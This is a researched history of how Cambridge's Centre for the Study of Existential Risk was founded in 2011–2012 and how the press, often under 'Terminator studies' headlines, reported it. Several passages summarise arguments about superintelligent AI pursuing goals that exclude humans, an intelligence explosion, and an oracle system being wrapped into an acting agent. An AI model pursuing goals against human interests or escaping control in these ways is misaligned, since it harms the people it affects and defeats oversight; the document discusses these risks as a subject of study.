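# The launch and press reception of Cambridge's centres for existential risk and the future of intelligence, 2012 to 2016

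## The idea of existential risk and who argued for it before 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) are research centres at the University of Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn announced CSER in November 2012 as a place to study how technology might cause human extinction. Much of the press called its subject "Terminator studies". CFI, which works on artificial intelligence and began with a £10 million grant, opened in October 2016 with a speech by the physicist Stephen Hawking.

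The ideas were older than either centre. A mathematician had set out the central argument about AI in the 1960s, and by 2012 small groups in Oxford and California had been working on it for years. The three founders came to the subject with rather different fears, which matters for how reporters later covered it.

### What counts as an existential risk

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. It would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

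A conventional world war would not meet this definition, and neither would a decade of Nazi-style rule over the globe, because humanity could recover from both. A disaster that permanently stunted humanity's prospects would qualify even if it did not cause extinction. A risk can also count even if nobody has shown that the disaster is physically possible. At the time of the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the explosion as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. On this view, ignorance about a danger is a reason to investigate it, and Price used the same reasoning in 2012.

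Bostrom also ranked the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly by probability, but stressed that he meant the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth, one place above an engineered virus and well above an asteroid. In his example of the AI case, the fault lies in the goal the machine's makers gave it, not in any rebellion. People ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

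### Good's argument about machines that design machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. No such machine existed in 2012, and the case for worrying about one rested largely on a short passage by I. J. "Jack" Good, a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park alongside Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

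1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, so long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

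The third step follows almost from the definition, but the fourth doesn't. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he didn't explain how fast each generation would improve on the last, or why the gains wouldn't peter out. The argument also has a gap at the start, because the definition begins well above human ability, while AGI, as people now use the term, begins at it. Good tried to close this gap. The scientist B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, when making human brains by the usual method was easier. Good's answer, a guess about cost on which much of the argument depends, was that if engineers could build an ordinary intellect at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

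Good was mostly hopeful. He opened by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Half in jest, he valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world, but he added that "the sign is uncertain" because the human race might become redundant.

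The University of Cambridge opened its press release on CSER with Good. Its press office kept his phrases about the last invention and the survival of man, and equated his ultraintelligent machine with AGI. It left out his condition that the machine be docile, which is where he raises the question of safety.

The press office was also wrong to write that Good "sat down" in 1965 and wrote the paper for New Scientist. His own catalogue, Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List*, lists the paper as number 397 and places it on pages 31 to 88 of volume 6 of Advances in Computers, an academic series. The library record for a later reprint gives the same volume. By his own note, Good finished a first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, working from talks from October 1962 and January 1963. He did publish a two-page article, "Logic of man and machine", in New Scientist on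 15 April 1965. *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) described it as a reply to the belief that no machine could ever equal a human mind. The press office most likely confused the two. The error is small but helps trace influence, because a news story that repeats it probably took its history from the release.

### Martin Rees and "Our Final Century"

Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book about catastrophe, "Our Final Century", in 2003, long before CSER. He recalled in the New Statesman (2014) that he had put a question mark after the title and that his publisher removed it. The American publishers changed the title to "Our Final Hour".

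The book's best-known claim is Rees's estimate that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would last to the end of the century, which Tickell quoted and disagreed with in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. The estimate was for civilisation, and Rees said explicitly in the New Statesman that he hadn't expected humanity to wipe itself out, only that it would be lucky to avoid "devastating setbacks". By Bostrom's definition, a setback from which people recover is not an existential risk, so the figure doesn't measure what CSER's name refers to. The distinction was easy to miss. The edition Tickell reviewed was subtitled "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". After CSER's launch, Whitehead's *Cambridge University study centre focuses on risks that could annihilate mankind* introduced the book as a study of the human race's chance of surviving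 the century and then, in the same sentence, gave the odds for civilisation.

Biotechnology worried Rees most. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, a newspaper essay published just before the book, Rees (2003) warned of engineered airborne viruses and of a world in which ordinary citizens might command the destructive power once held by the leaders of nuclear states. He wrote that "a fanatic or weirdo" with the mentality of someone who designs computer viruses would be enough, without a terror network. The essay mentions "cyber" threats and minds modified by chip implants, but not hostile AI.

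Turney's (2003) review for the Independent, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, listed super-intelligent robots with genetically modified organisms and self-reproducing nanomachines, then moved on to what he took to be the book's real subject, "bio-error or bio-terror". He reported that Rees had staked $1,000 on a prediction that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later took a version of the bet. UnHerd put the stake at $400 and quoted terms that referred to a million "casualties", a looser test than deaths. The philosopher A. C. Grayling had much the same impression of the book as Turney. In *Apocalypse Now*, he summed up its dangers as nuclear, biological and environmental, and praised it for containing no scaremongering.

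### The groups in California and Oxford

People most concerned about AI had their own organisation by then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, the date given in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. They first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, Yudkowsky had concluded within about three years that such AI would not share human values unless somebody worked out how to make it do so, and the institute turned to that problem. It spread the idea through an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's essays, which led to the online forum LessWrong.

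Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford University in 2005 with funding from the Oxford Martin School, then called the James Martin 21st Century School, according to the school's *The Future of Humanity Institute*.

The institute was small and did not initially focus on AI. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) wrote that it had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, and that its first big project was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI was one topic among several at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where Yudkowsky spoke. The focus shifted to AI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg wrote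 that many of the institute's topics had once met "sneers of derision", so being at Oxford had not by itself made them respectable.

### Jaan Tallinn, engineer and donor

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, came to the subject through the Singularity Institute in California. In an interview with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute's representatives said that he had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas, found none and become a donor. They were naming their most impressive supporters, so they may have polished the story a little. Fortune (2020) reported that he also gave money to FHI.

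Before CSER, Tallinn discussed his views with GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky by phone and email. In the edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and compared his frame of mind to that of a man with a terminal disease. He argued that intelligence was plainly explosive, given what human intelligence had done to the planet in 100,000 years. He said that people had killed off many species as a side effect of other activities, and that a far more capable machine might do the same to people.

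Karnofsky thought it was too early for useful safety work, and compared it to trying to design Facebook before the internet. He also doubted that a powerful AI had to act in the world. It might work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn replied that such a system would be unstable, because anyone could connect it to a simple program that queried it for the best action and then carried that action out. Karnofsky agreed that this was a danger but worried more about a person using the AI to seize power. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that the institute's notions of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to what actually happened.

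The exchange mentions nanotechnology and biotechnology only in passing, as other things that might get out of control. Rees emphasised these instead. His typical catastrophe involved a malicious or careless person and pathogens of a kind that already existed. Tallinn worried about a machine that nobody had built, which could cause a catastrophe without anyone meaning harm. Rees expected setbacks to civilisation, while Tallinn feared that everyone would die. One centre could reasonably study both dangers, but a headline could feature only one. The nearest familiar comparison for Tallinn's worry was a film, whereas a reporter could cover an engineered plague as a health or terrorism story.

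### AI in the press before Cambridge

Journalists had been writing about machines as rivals since Good's day. Burck (1964) asked in Fortune, "Will the computer outwit man?", though he also explained how hard it was to program a machine to recognise patterns. Six years later, Darrach (1970) described a visit to a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in *Shaky, the first electronic person*. The subtitle described the "fascinating and fearsome reality" of a machine with a mind of its own. Darrach wrote that the robot looked at first like an ice-cream van in need of paint, and that he saw no sign in the face of the scientist who introduced it that he was being teased.

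These articles and Turney's 2003 review, which gives the robots part of one sentence, show that newspapers before 2012 could treat the subject with either alarm or near-indifference. There are too few of them to show which was more common. Reporters did not invent the link with cinema. Good had complained that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction, and he later advised Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey", the 1968 film in which a ship's computer turns on its crew. Cambridge's press office mentioned the Kubrick connection in the second paragraph of its story about Good.

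## How Price, Rees and Tallinn founded and announced the first centre, 2011 to November 2012

Huw Price already had his Cambridge job when he met Jaan Tallinn. He was a professor of philosophy in Sydney, working on time, causation and the foundations of physics, when Cambridge elected him to its Bertrand Russell chair. Cambridge University Reporter's *Vacancies, appointments, etc* (2011) carried the notice on 11 May, with a start date of 1 October. The appointment was unrelated to catastrophic risk, though Price later liked to point out that Russell had spent his last years trying to protect humanity from nuclear war.

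### The taxi in Copenhagen

On his way to England, Price stopped at several European conferences, including one in Copenhagen run by FQXi, a body that funds research on basic questions in physics. Tallinn spoke there on 30 August 2011, and a blogger who heard him described the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon build an AI superior to themselves, and he wished more of them would think about the danger. The blogger expected this to take much longer, thought a really intelligent species would have no reason to destroy life, and admitted to not taking the matter very seriously.

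Price and Tallinn then happened to share a taxi to the conference dinner, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015). Price asked what Tallinn did these days. Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to pay attention to the risk from AI. He also made a remark about his own chances of dying in an AI accident, which Price would repeat for years. In Price's newspaper essay *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Tallinn puts those chances as high as his chances of dying from heart disease or cancer. In the university's press release he puts them higher, but only in his "pessimistic moments". Both versions are Price's paraphrases, and they are consistent with the double-digit probability of death from AGI that Tallinn gave Holden Karnofsky in the same year as the taxi ride.

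Price had heard of the intelligence explosion before, but he had never met anyone who treated it as urgent, least of all someone with such a solid career in software. Tallinn's standing therefore did much to persuade him, and Price soon planned to use Cambridge's standing to persuade others in much the same way.

### Tallinn's lecture and the agreement with Rees

Martin Rees was then Master of Trinity College. Price knew him a little, through philosophers and physicists who worked on cosmology, and knew of his writing on dangerous technology. Price thought he could act as a "catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn and their circles. After he arrived in October, he talked to Rees, and they arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture.

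Tallinn gave the talk on 1 February 2012 at Corpus Christi College, for the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), and it was fully booked. The abstract, in CSaP's *The intelligence stairway* (2012), describes a sequence in which a process produces something better than itself at steering the future. Evolution produced humans, whose technology then largely replaced evolution in shaping the planet. If that technology produced computers smarter than their makers, human-driven progress might end in the same way, and an intelligence explosion driven by machines would begin.

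In *The Intelligence Stairway*, an intern's report for CSaP, Loveless (2012) wrote that Tallinn thought AGI would most likely emerge by accident, from a bug in an AI program, and wanted policy to guard against such accidents. Loveless also reported the claims that perhaps 300 people in the world could create AGI, that nobody regulated them, and that an ecological catastrophe was almost inevitable once a machine had control. The report described AGI as machines with self-awareness, though Tallinn's argument doesn't depend on self-awareness. That spring, Price explained the danger as a clever "optimiser" running some particular process, which might learn to modify its own code and run away faster than people could think. It would have nothing like human goals. Loveless began the report by assuring readers that this was "not the plot of a science fiction film", nine months before any newspaper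 made the comparison with the Terminator.

The columnist John Naughton attended the talk, expecting it to be about internet telephony. His *Are we really "evolution's biggest mistake"?* described a packed house that was "intrigued but unconvinced". One listener was almost derisive about Tallinn's examples, which included chess computers and Apple's voice assistant Siri. Naughton himself couldn't see how superior machines would lead to environmental catastrophe. But he noticed that people did worry about runaway accidents in biotechnology, and wondered whether they ignored AGI only because they could not imagine a machine smarter than themselves. His colleague Anil Madhavapeddy thought that an ordinary computer virus might well trigger a disaster by mistake, and that talk of AGI distracted from the urgent work of fixing insecure systems.

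The lecture brought the three founders together, and by Hebden's account they agreed at that meeting to establish the centre. Within a few months Price described the plan to a Cambridge colleague, Tim Crane, in an interview recorded some time between February and May 2012. *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription* is the earliest first-hand account of the plan. The founders had an advisory board and were looking for money, which Price was "pretty sure" they would find. By existential risk he meant developments in human technology that could threaten the survival of the species, a narrower sense than Bostrom's. He was "not at all convinced" by Tallinn's catastrophe scenario, but he expected machines much smarter than people within a century or two and thought that was reason enough to start thinking about it early.

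### The project goes public

The first public notice seems to have been a few lines on the forum LessWrong. *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University* (2012) said that Cambridge had joined the other groups in the field, that good people were involved so far, and that the output would depend "hugely on who they pick to run the thing". One commenter was uneasy to see Bostrom's name again, arguing that if the same few people sat on every such body, the bodies would all share the same blind spots.

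The notice is undated. Another forum member, betterthanwell (2012), in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, dated it to April and believed that the university had also announced the centre then. Price dated the centre's online presence to June, when its website opened, but he was looking back three years later, and the founders may well have put out an earlier notice.

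By the end of June the founders were using the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk, and hoped to build a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), posted on 29 June, reproduced their statement. They listed dangers from AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. They admitted that it was hard to assess how serious these were, and called that difficulty itself "a cause for concern". They were convinced that there was "nowhere on the planet better suited" to such a centre, and wanted to direct a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and reputation towards it. They promised a prospectus and invited offers of support.

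Eight advisers came with the statement. Three were at Cambridge:

- David Cleevely, founding director of CSaP, which had hosted Tallinn's lecture
- Tim Crane, professor of philosophy, who had interviewed Price
- David Spiegelhalter, professor of the public understanding of risk

The other five were Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers, the Harvard geneticist George Church, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jonathan Wiener, a professor of law and public policy at Duke University. By the titles given, none of the eight held a post in computer science, although AI came first on the founders' list of dangers. Stephen Hawking, the most famous scientist later connected with the centre, was not named at first but appears in an update from August 2013.

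io9, a website about science and science fiction, interviewed Rees under the headline "The Astronomer Royal tells io9 how he plans to save humanity from extinction". The page carries no date. It uses the project's early name, describes the founding as recent and names the same outside advisers as the June list, so the interview very probably belongs to the summer or early autumn of 2012. Rees said that it was "early days". He spoke of threats that were improbable but enormous, and of error as much as malice, and would not pick out one technology as the worst. Asked whether he had changed his old 50-50 odds, he said "about the same", and again spoke of something that would set civilisation back. The interviewer had introduced the figure as humanity's chance of surviving the century, though Rees had given it for civilisation.

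Bostrom told io9 that if the Cambridge project fully succeeded, it might raise humanity's total effort to secure its long-term future "by maybe one fifth". The estimate was not based on a budget or staff list. He apparently thought the field was so small that one unfunded project at one university could add that much.

On 5 August Price and Tallinn published an essay on AI, which survives as CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012). They began with suspicious packages, which police now send robots to deal with, and then asked, "But what if the robots are the risk?" They also quoted the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who, when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people, answered, "Yes, but only briefly". The founders used a robot and a science-fiction writer to catch readers' attention some months before reporters did the same.

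### "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future"

The university issued its press release under that title on Sunday 25 November 2012, according to *Light cycles* (University of Cambridge, 2012), a page of its news listings. In the summary at the top, the university said that a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer were proposing a centre to address "extinction-level" risks, from biotechnology to artificial intelligence.

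The University of Cambridge press office then began its piece with I. J. Good, his ultraintelligent machine and his work for Stanley Kubrick on "2001: A Space Odyssey". After a paragraph on how far computers had spread, the writer countered Good's optimism by asking whether accelerating technology might be "the very thing that will end us". The piece then introduced the centre and listed its subjects as biotechnology and nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". The word "even" makes AI sound like the outlier, but nearly all the rest of the piece is about AI.

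Price then said that intelligence might escape "the constraints of biology" at some point in this century or the next, and that there could be a "Pandora's box" moment with AGI that would be disastrous if people missed it. He did not claim to predict this, and thought somebody ought to study it because nobody could. The story of Tallinn and the AI accident followed, to explain how Price had become interested.

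The release sets out the case that such machines are possible. Brains show that matter can think, and because a brain fits inside a skull, the complexity required is limited. Computing power was doubling every two years, and Price and Tallinn thought it irresponsible to assume that computers would never reach that level of complexity. The critical moment might come when computers could write programs as well as people can, and so develop their own technology. The example of the brain is a strong reply to anyone who thinks machine intelligence is impossible in principle. The argument from growing computing power is much weaker. The doubling comes from Moore's law, which concerns chips, and a computer with as many parts as a brain is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to program it. The founders acknowledged large uncertainties and considered them a further reason for research.

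Price then asked readers to imagine competing for resources with the dominant species, as gorillas do. People are driving gorillas to extinction by arranging the gorillas' environment to suit themselves, not out of hostility. This makes the comparison the part of the release least like a film about robots at war with humanity.

The release does not contain the words "Terminator" or "robot". The only film it mentions is "2001", as a detail of Good's career, and it leaves out the murderous computer in the plot. Reporters who wrote about the Terminator the next day added the reference themselves. The press office had, however, put thinking machines, human extinction and a Hollywood connection in the first few paragraphs.

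The announcement gave reporters very little to write about other than AI. It mentions biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change only in lists, with no example of how any of them might kill everyone. Price is the only founder quoted directly. Rees, whose chief worry was biotechnology, is first named about three-quarters of the way through. The emphasis on AI reflects how the project began more than what it planned to study. The project started with a conversation about AI, and Hebden credits Rees's influence with broadening it to synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering.

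### Price's argument for respectability

Towards the end, Price conceded that some of these ideas could seem far-fetched, like science fiction, and he based his case for the centre on this. He argued that scientists avoid subjects that may make them look foolish, so if one of those subjects is a real danger, it goes unexamined for reasons unrelated to the evidence. He called this neglect "an additional danger". An old and famous scientific university, he argued, could counter it by giving the issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve".

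The argument doesn't fully support the last three words. Price had just said that people had a poor understanding of how significant the risks were. That is a reason to investigate the risks, but whether the claims about them deserve respect depends on the results.

Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalled telling Rees in spring 2012 that some of the topics they had in mind seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. From then on they saw the centre as a "reputational counterweight" that would nudge neglected subjects away from the fringe, so that researchers could find out which needed attention and which could safely go back there. Price's recollection is the only source for the conversation, but the founders had already written about steering Cambridge's reputation towards the problem in their June 2012 statement, so he did not invent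 the motive afterwards.

A subject may also have a bad reputation because it deserves one. Price accepted that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have later triumphed. But he argued that science should consider a wider range of claims about such dangers than it usually does, because taking a false alarm seriously wastes some research money, whereas dismissing a true one might mean losing everything. That justifies looking at strange claims in general, but it isn't evidence for any particular claim, and it gives a centre with a handful of researchers no way to choose which to examine first. Price applied the same reasoning to cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can take place near room temperature, which most physicists think deserves its bad reputation. He had begun following the subject again in late 2011, about the time he was first talking to Rees, and came to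 argue that scientists ignored it because anyone who took it seriously risked their own reputation.

By his 2022 account, Price meant to use the reputations of both Cambridge and "our distinguished supporters and collaborators". He told Hebden that the founders had deliberately filled the advisory board with extremely well-respected people to counter any impression of flakiness. They may have had good reason to want both the university's reputation and their supporters', given the derision that Bostrom's institute had met at Oxford. Because the founders presented the two to the public together, it is hard to tell how much the Cambridge name itself did for the subject.

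### What existed on the day

The centre had no staff or building when the university announced it. In a post of 26 November, betterthanwell remarked that CSER did not seem to have published anything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then project manager at FHI, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, replied in a comment that this was because CSER didn't "exist yet in a practical sense". The founders had established it, he explained, but they employed nobody and were still gathering seed funding. The following August, he wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013) that the announcement had come before any physical research centre or long-term funding.

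Ó hÉigeartaigh later ran CSER. Hebden says he joined in November 2012, but Ó hÉigeartaigh's own comment from that month contradicts this. He wrote that he was in touch with the people behind the centre but had no official involvement with it, and in the update he said that FHI's collaboration began with an approach from Price after the launch. He was therefore a friendly and well-informed outsider when he wrote that CSER had carried out "a deliberate and well-orchestrated 'media splash' campaign" over the previous week. He believed the campaign was now over. He added that big names and a good support structure in Cambridge had helped, and that he was pleased the term "existential risk" was getting out at all.

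His comment is evidence of how much attention the Cambridge name could attract by itself. The three founders, the university and the subject had all been public since the spring or early summer. In those months the project drew notices from places such as LessWrong, the Kurzweil Library and io9, whose readers were already interested in the future. Betterthanwell belonged to the forum that had carried the news in April, but had not heard of the centre until an hour before writing the November post. By then the BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post were all covering it, after the university's official release and a week of organised publicity. The release itself used the Cambridge name, and the same text from a less famous university might have had far less effect. But the name had been attached to the project for months before most newspapers took any interest.

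## What newspapers and broadcasters made of it in November and December 2012

The Associated Press (AP) was one of the first to report on the centre. Its reporter Sylvia Hui wrote *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* on Sunday 25 November 2012, the day of the university's release. Hui (2012) asked whether computers could take over the world or whether that was just science fiction, and reported that Cambridge scholars thought the question deserved serious study. The story does not mention the Terminator; the only film in it is "2001: A Space Odyssey", whose computer, HAL, gets one sentence.

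Hui had evidently spoken to Price, because her story quotes remarks that are not in the release. Price told her that people tended to see the subject as "a flakey concern", and that he wanted to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community". He feared "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". That is the founders' argument about AI in brief, and it is quite unlike the plot of "The Terminator", the 1984 film in which a military computer system called Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity.

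Other papers reprinted Hui's story in full or in part. The Inquirer in the Philippines ran the full text on Monday morning as *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012), with a photograph of a German research robot at a trade fair. In London, the Independent ran Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012), which mentioned the Will Smith film "I, Robot" and included a picture of a violin-playing Toyota robot. Legge's last two paragraphs match Hui's almost word for word, and the article repeats Hui's misspelling of Tallinn's first name as "Jann".

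Some readers thought of science fiction without prompting from the tabloids. *The end of the world is nigh* (2012), a thread started on the forum MetaFilter that Sunday afternoon, linked to the university and the first news stories. Within an hour, one member had imagined the project as a television series with a supersonic jet and a robot dog that shows disturbing signs of becoming self-aware. Another objected that the project had no ecologists, although ecological collapse was a danger "we absolutely know" existed. A third pointed out that one adviser worked on environmental policy.

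### Where "Terminator studies" came from

By Monday a second version of the story was spreading, which led with the Terminator films. Fox News reprinted it from the Sun, a British tabloid, under the headline *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, with two pictures credited to Orion Pictures, which released the first film. The story opened with the news that Cambridge would have a centre for "Terminator studies", where top scientists would study the threat from robots. It then listed the "four greatest threats" to the human species as AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology.

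Fox's print version of the page is wrongly dated 22 October 2015. The web address that betterthanwell copied into a LessWrong post in November 2012 includes the date 26 November 2012. Anyone who trusted the print page would place one of the clearest examples of 2012 coverage three years too late, close to the opening of the second centre, and could badly misjudge how reporting had changed.

The Daily Mail ran a very similar story. Its headline referred to a "Terminator centre" and a "new faculty", though the centre had no staff. Anders Sandberg of FHI collected it with several other headlines for the blog Practical Ethics. Indian agencies rewrote the story, and it appeared, credited to the Mail, in the Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) and The Indian Panorama's *Cambridge to study risks posed by robots*. Judging by their web addresses,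 the Hindustan Times and the Economic Times both used "Terminator Centre" in their headlines. Italy's Blitz Quotidiano reported that the centre had been renamed the "Terminator Centre". Although Rees's "Our Final Century" is mostly about other subjects, Blitz Quotidiano also said that he had set out the theory of a machine revolt in it.

Nobody can now establish who first used the phrase "Terminator studies". The earliest use with a known time is in Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, whose web address includes the time 03:39 on 26 November. But Slashdot, a technology news forum, was quoting another article, so the phrase is older. The quoted sentences closely resemble the text published in India and credited to the Daily Mail, so the Mail is the likely source.

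The Huffington Post may have used the Terminator phrase even earlier. MetaFilter members linked to its story on the Sunday, and *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (Satherley, 2012), a New Zealand broadcaster's report, credits the Huffington Post with the list of "four greatest threats". That list usually appeared with the Terminator phrase, so the Huffington Post may well have used both. The phrase could therefore have started with the Sun, the Mail, the Huffington Post or some fourth outlet.

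The founders are unlikely to have coined the phrase "Terminator Studies". The Sun and the Indian papers put it in quotation marks without naming a speaker, and the university's release doesn't mention the film. Even so, the phrase soon looked like a nickname the centre had acquired. The Mancunion, a student newspaper in Manchester, wrote in *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'* that the centre was "being dubbed" the Terminator Studies department, without saying that newspapers were the ones calling it that.

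### Which dangers the centre would study

Reporters also disagreed about what the centre was for. The University of Cambridge had put AI last in its release, while the founders' website put it first. Despite its title, Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) quoted the website's sentence in full.

The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* seems to take its list of dangers from the same sentence on the website, but leaves out AI, which came first. It lists "biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change", the website's remaining items in their original order. Perhaps the writer thought that the headline had already covered AI. The picture shows the Terminator, and the caption explains that the machines in the film turn on the humans. Readers who saw only the headline and picture would have thought that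 AI was the only danger to be studied, although the list omits it.

The tabloid list also includes nuclear war, which is in neither the release nor the website's statement. It probably came from Rees. In New Scientist, Coghlan (2012), *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, quoted Rees and gave much the same four dangers as examples: robots that escape control, nuclear war, plagues designed in laboratories and climate change. The tabloids called them the "four greatest threats", a ranking the founders had not made in the release or on the website.

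SiliconANGLE, an American technology site, mixed up the two lists in *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012), giving the BBC's four dangers the tabloids' label. It therefore left AI out of the four greatest threats to humanity, which it said had been identified by a centre set up to assess an "artificially intelligent nemesis".

| Where the list appeared | Dangers in the order given | Place of AI |
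|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge release | Biotechnology and nanotechnology, extreme climate change, AI | Last |
| The founders' website | AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, extreme climate change | First |
| BBC | Biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology, climate change | Missing |
| Fox News, from the Sun | AI, climate change, nuclear war, rogue biotechnology | First |
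| Coghlan in New Scientist | Robots, nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues, climate change | First |
| SiliconANGLE | Artificial life, biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change | Missing |

The trade magazine StrategicRisk, in *Cambridge University to open new centre to study threat*, presented the four greatest threats as the centre's own proposed programme and described Rees's nine-year-old book as recent. Higher Ed Dive, a site for American college administrators, drew on the Fox text, in which Rees had spoken of "low-probability high-consequence" events. It changed the phrase to "low-probability high-risk" and gave the Terminator films as the example, which Rees had not done.

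### How a reporter's words became a quotation from Price

SiliconANGLE's story also contains a sentence that Price probably never spoke. It took three steps to produce:

1. Hui quoted Price on machines that are "not malicious" but whose interests don't include people. She led into the quotation in her own words, writing that humans would risk being at the mercy of such machines. She did not mention robots there.
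2. The BBC's writer kept the quotation and rewrote the lead-in. Now it was "as robots and computers become smarter than humans" that people might find themselves at the machines' mercy. These words were still outside the quotation marks.
3. SiliconANGLE moved the opening quotation mark to the start of the sentence, so that Price appeared to have said all of it, robots included.

Press coverage similarly altered another remark. Price had told Hui that, since nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". The BBC replaced "the concerns" with concerns about "a potential robot uprising" and quoted only the word "dangerous". The robotics site Robohub copied that version and the BBC's list of dangers the same day in Waibel (2012), *Robot uprising risk to be studied*. SiliconANGLE attributed the uprising warning to Price personally and reworked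 the BBC's closing joke that the centre would open the following year if the human race survived that long.

The BBC credited Price's remarks to Agence France-Presse (AFP), and SiliconANGLE repeated the credit. The same words appear in Hui's story for AP. Price may have given both agencies the same lines, but the wording is so close that the BBC may have mixed up the initials.

None of these changes is large, and they may have happened without anyone meaning to mislead. Each writer simplified the sentence slightly, and each version was closer to the film. Sandberg made the general point on Practical Ethics that media distort a story further each time they copy from one another.

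In Sandberg's copy, the headline in The Register, a British technology site, includes the words "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer", in quotation marks. It came from Tallinn's remark in the release about how he rated his own risk of dying in an AI accident in his pessimistic moments. The headline applied the remark to everyone and left out that he felt this way only at times.

Some errors show where a writer got the material. The Millennium Post and RTTNews' *Cambridge Univ To Open Center For "terminator-like Studies"* both repeated the university's error of crediting Good's paper to New Scientist. RTTNews also renamed the centre the Centre for the Study of External Risk. Complex mistakenly attributed Price's comparison with gorillas, which is in the release, to an interview with The Register. The release describes Price as the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy and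 one of the three founders. In *Cambridge University To Establish A Center For Terminator Studies*, the entertainment site Giant Freakin Robot left out Price, named Bertrand Russell, who had died in 1970, as one of the founders, and quoted him on the dangers of AGI.

### A count of sixteen stories

On 26 November betterthanwell listed links to 16 stories from the previous two days, and a LessWrong commenter called Manfred went through them. It is the nearest thing to a measurement of the launch coverage made at the time. Manfred found that:

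- 8 of the 16 (50 per cent) had a picture from the Terminator films
- 11 (69 per cent) referred to the films in the text
- 1 (6 per cent), the New Scientist story, had no Terminator picture and no mention of HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger, the films' star

Manfred added that some stories had only the picture and others only the words. So at least 12 of the 16 (75 per cent) used the Terminator in one form or the other, and at most 15 (94 per cent), since New Scientist did not. Sandberg exaggerated, understandably, when he said that red-eyed robot heads "invariably" accompanied the headlines.

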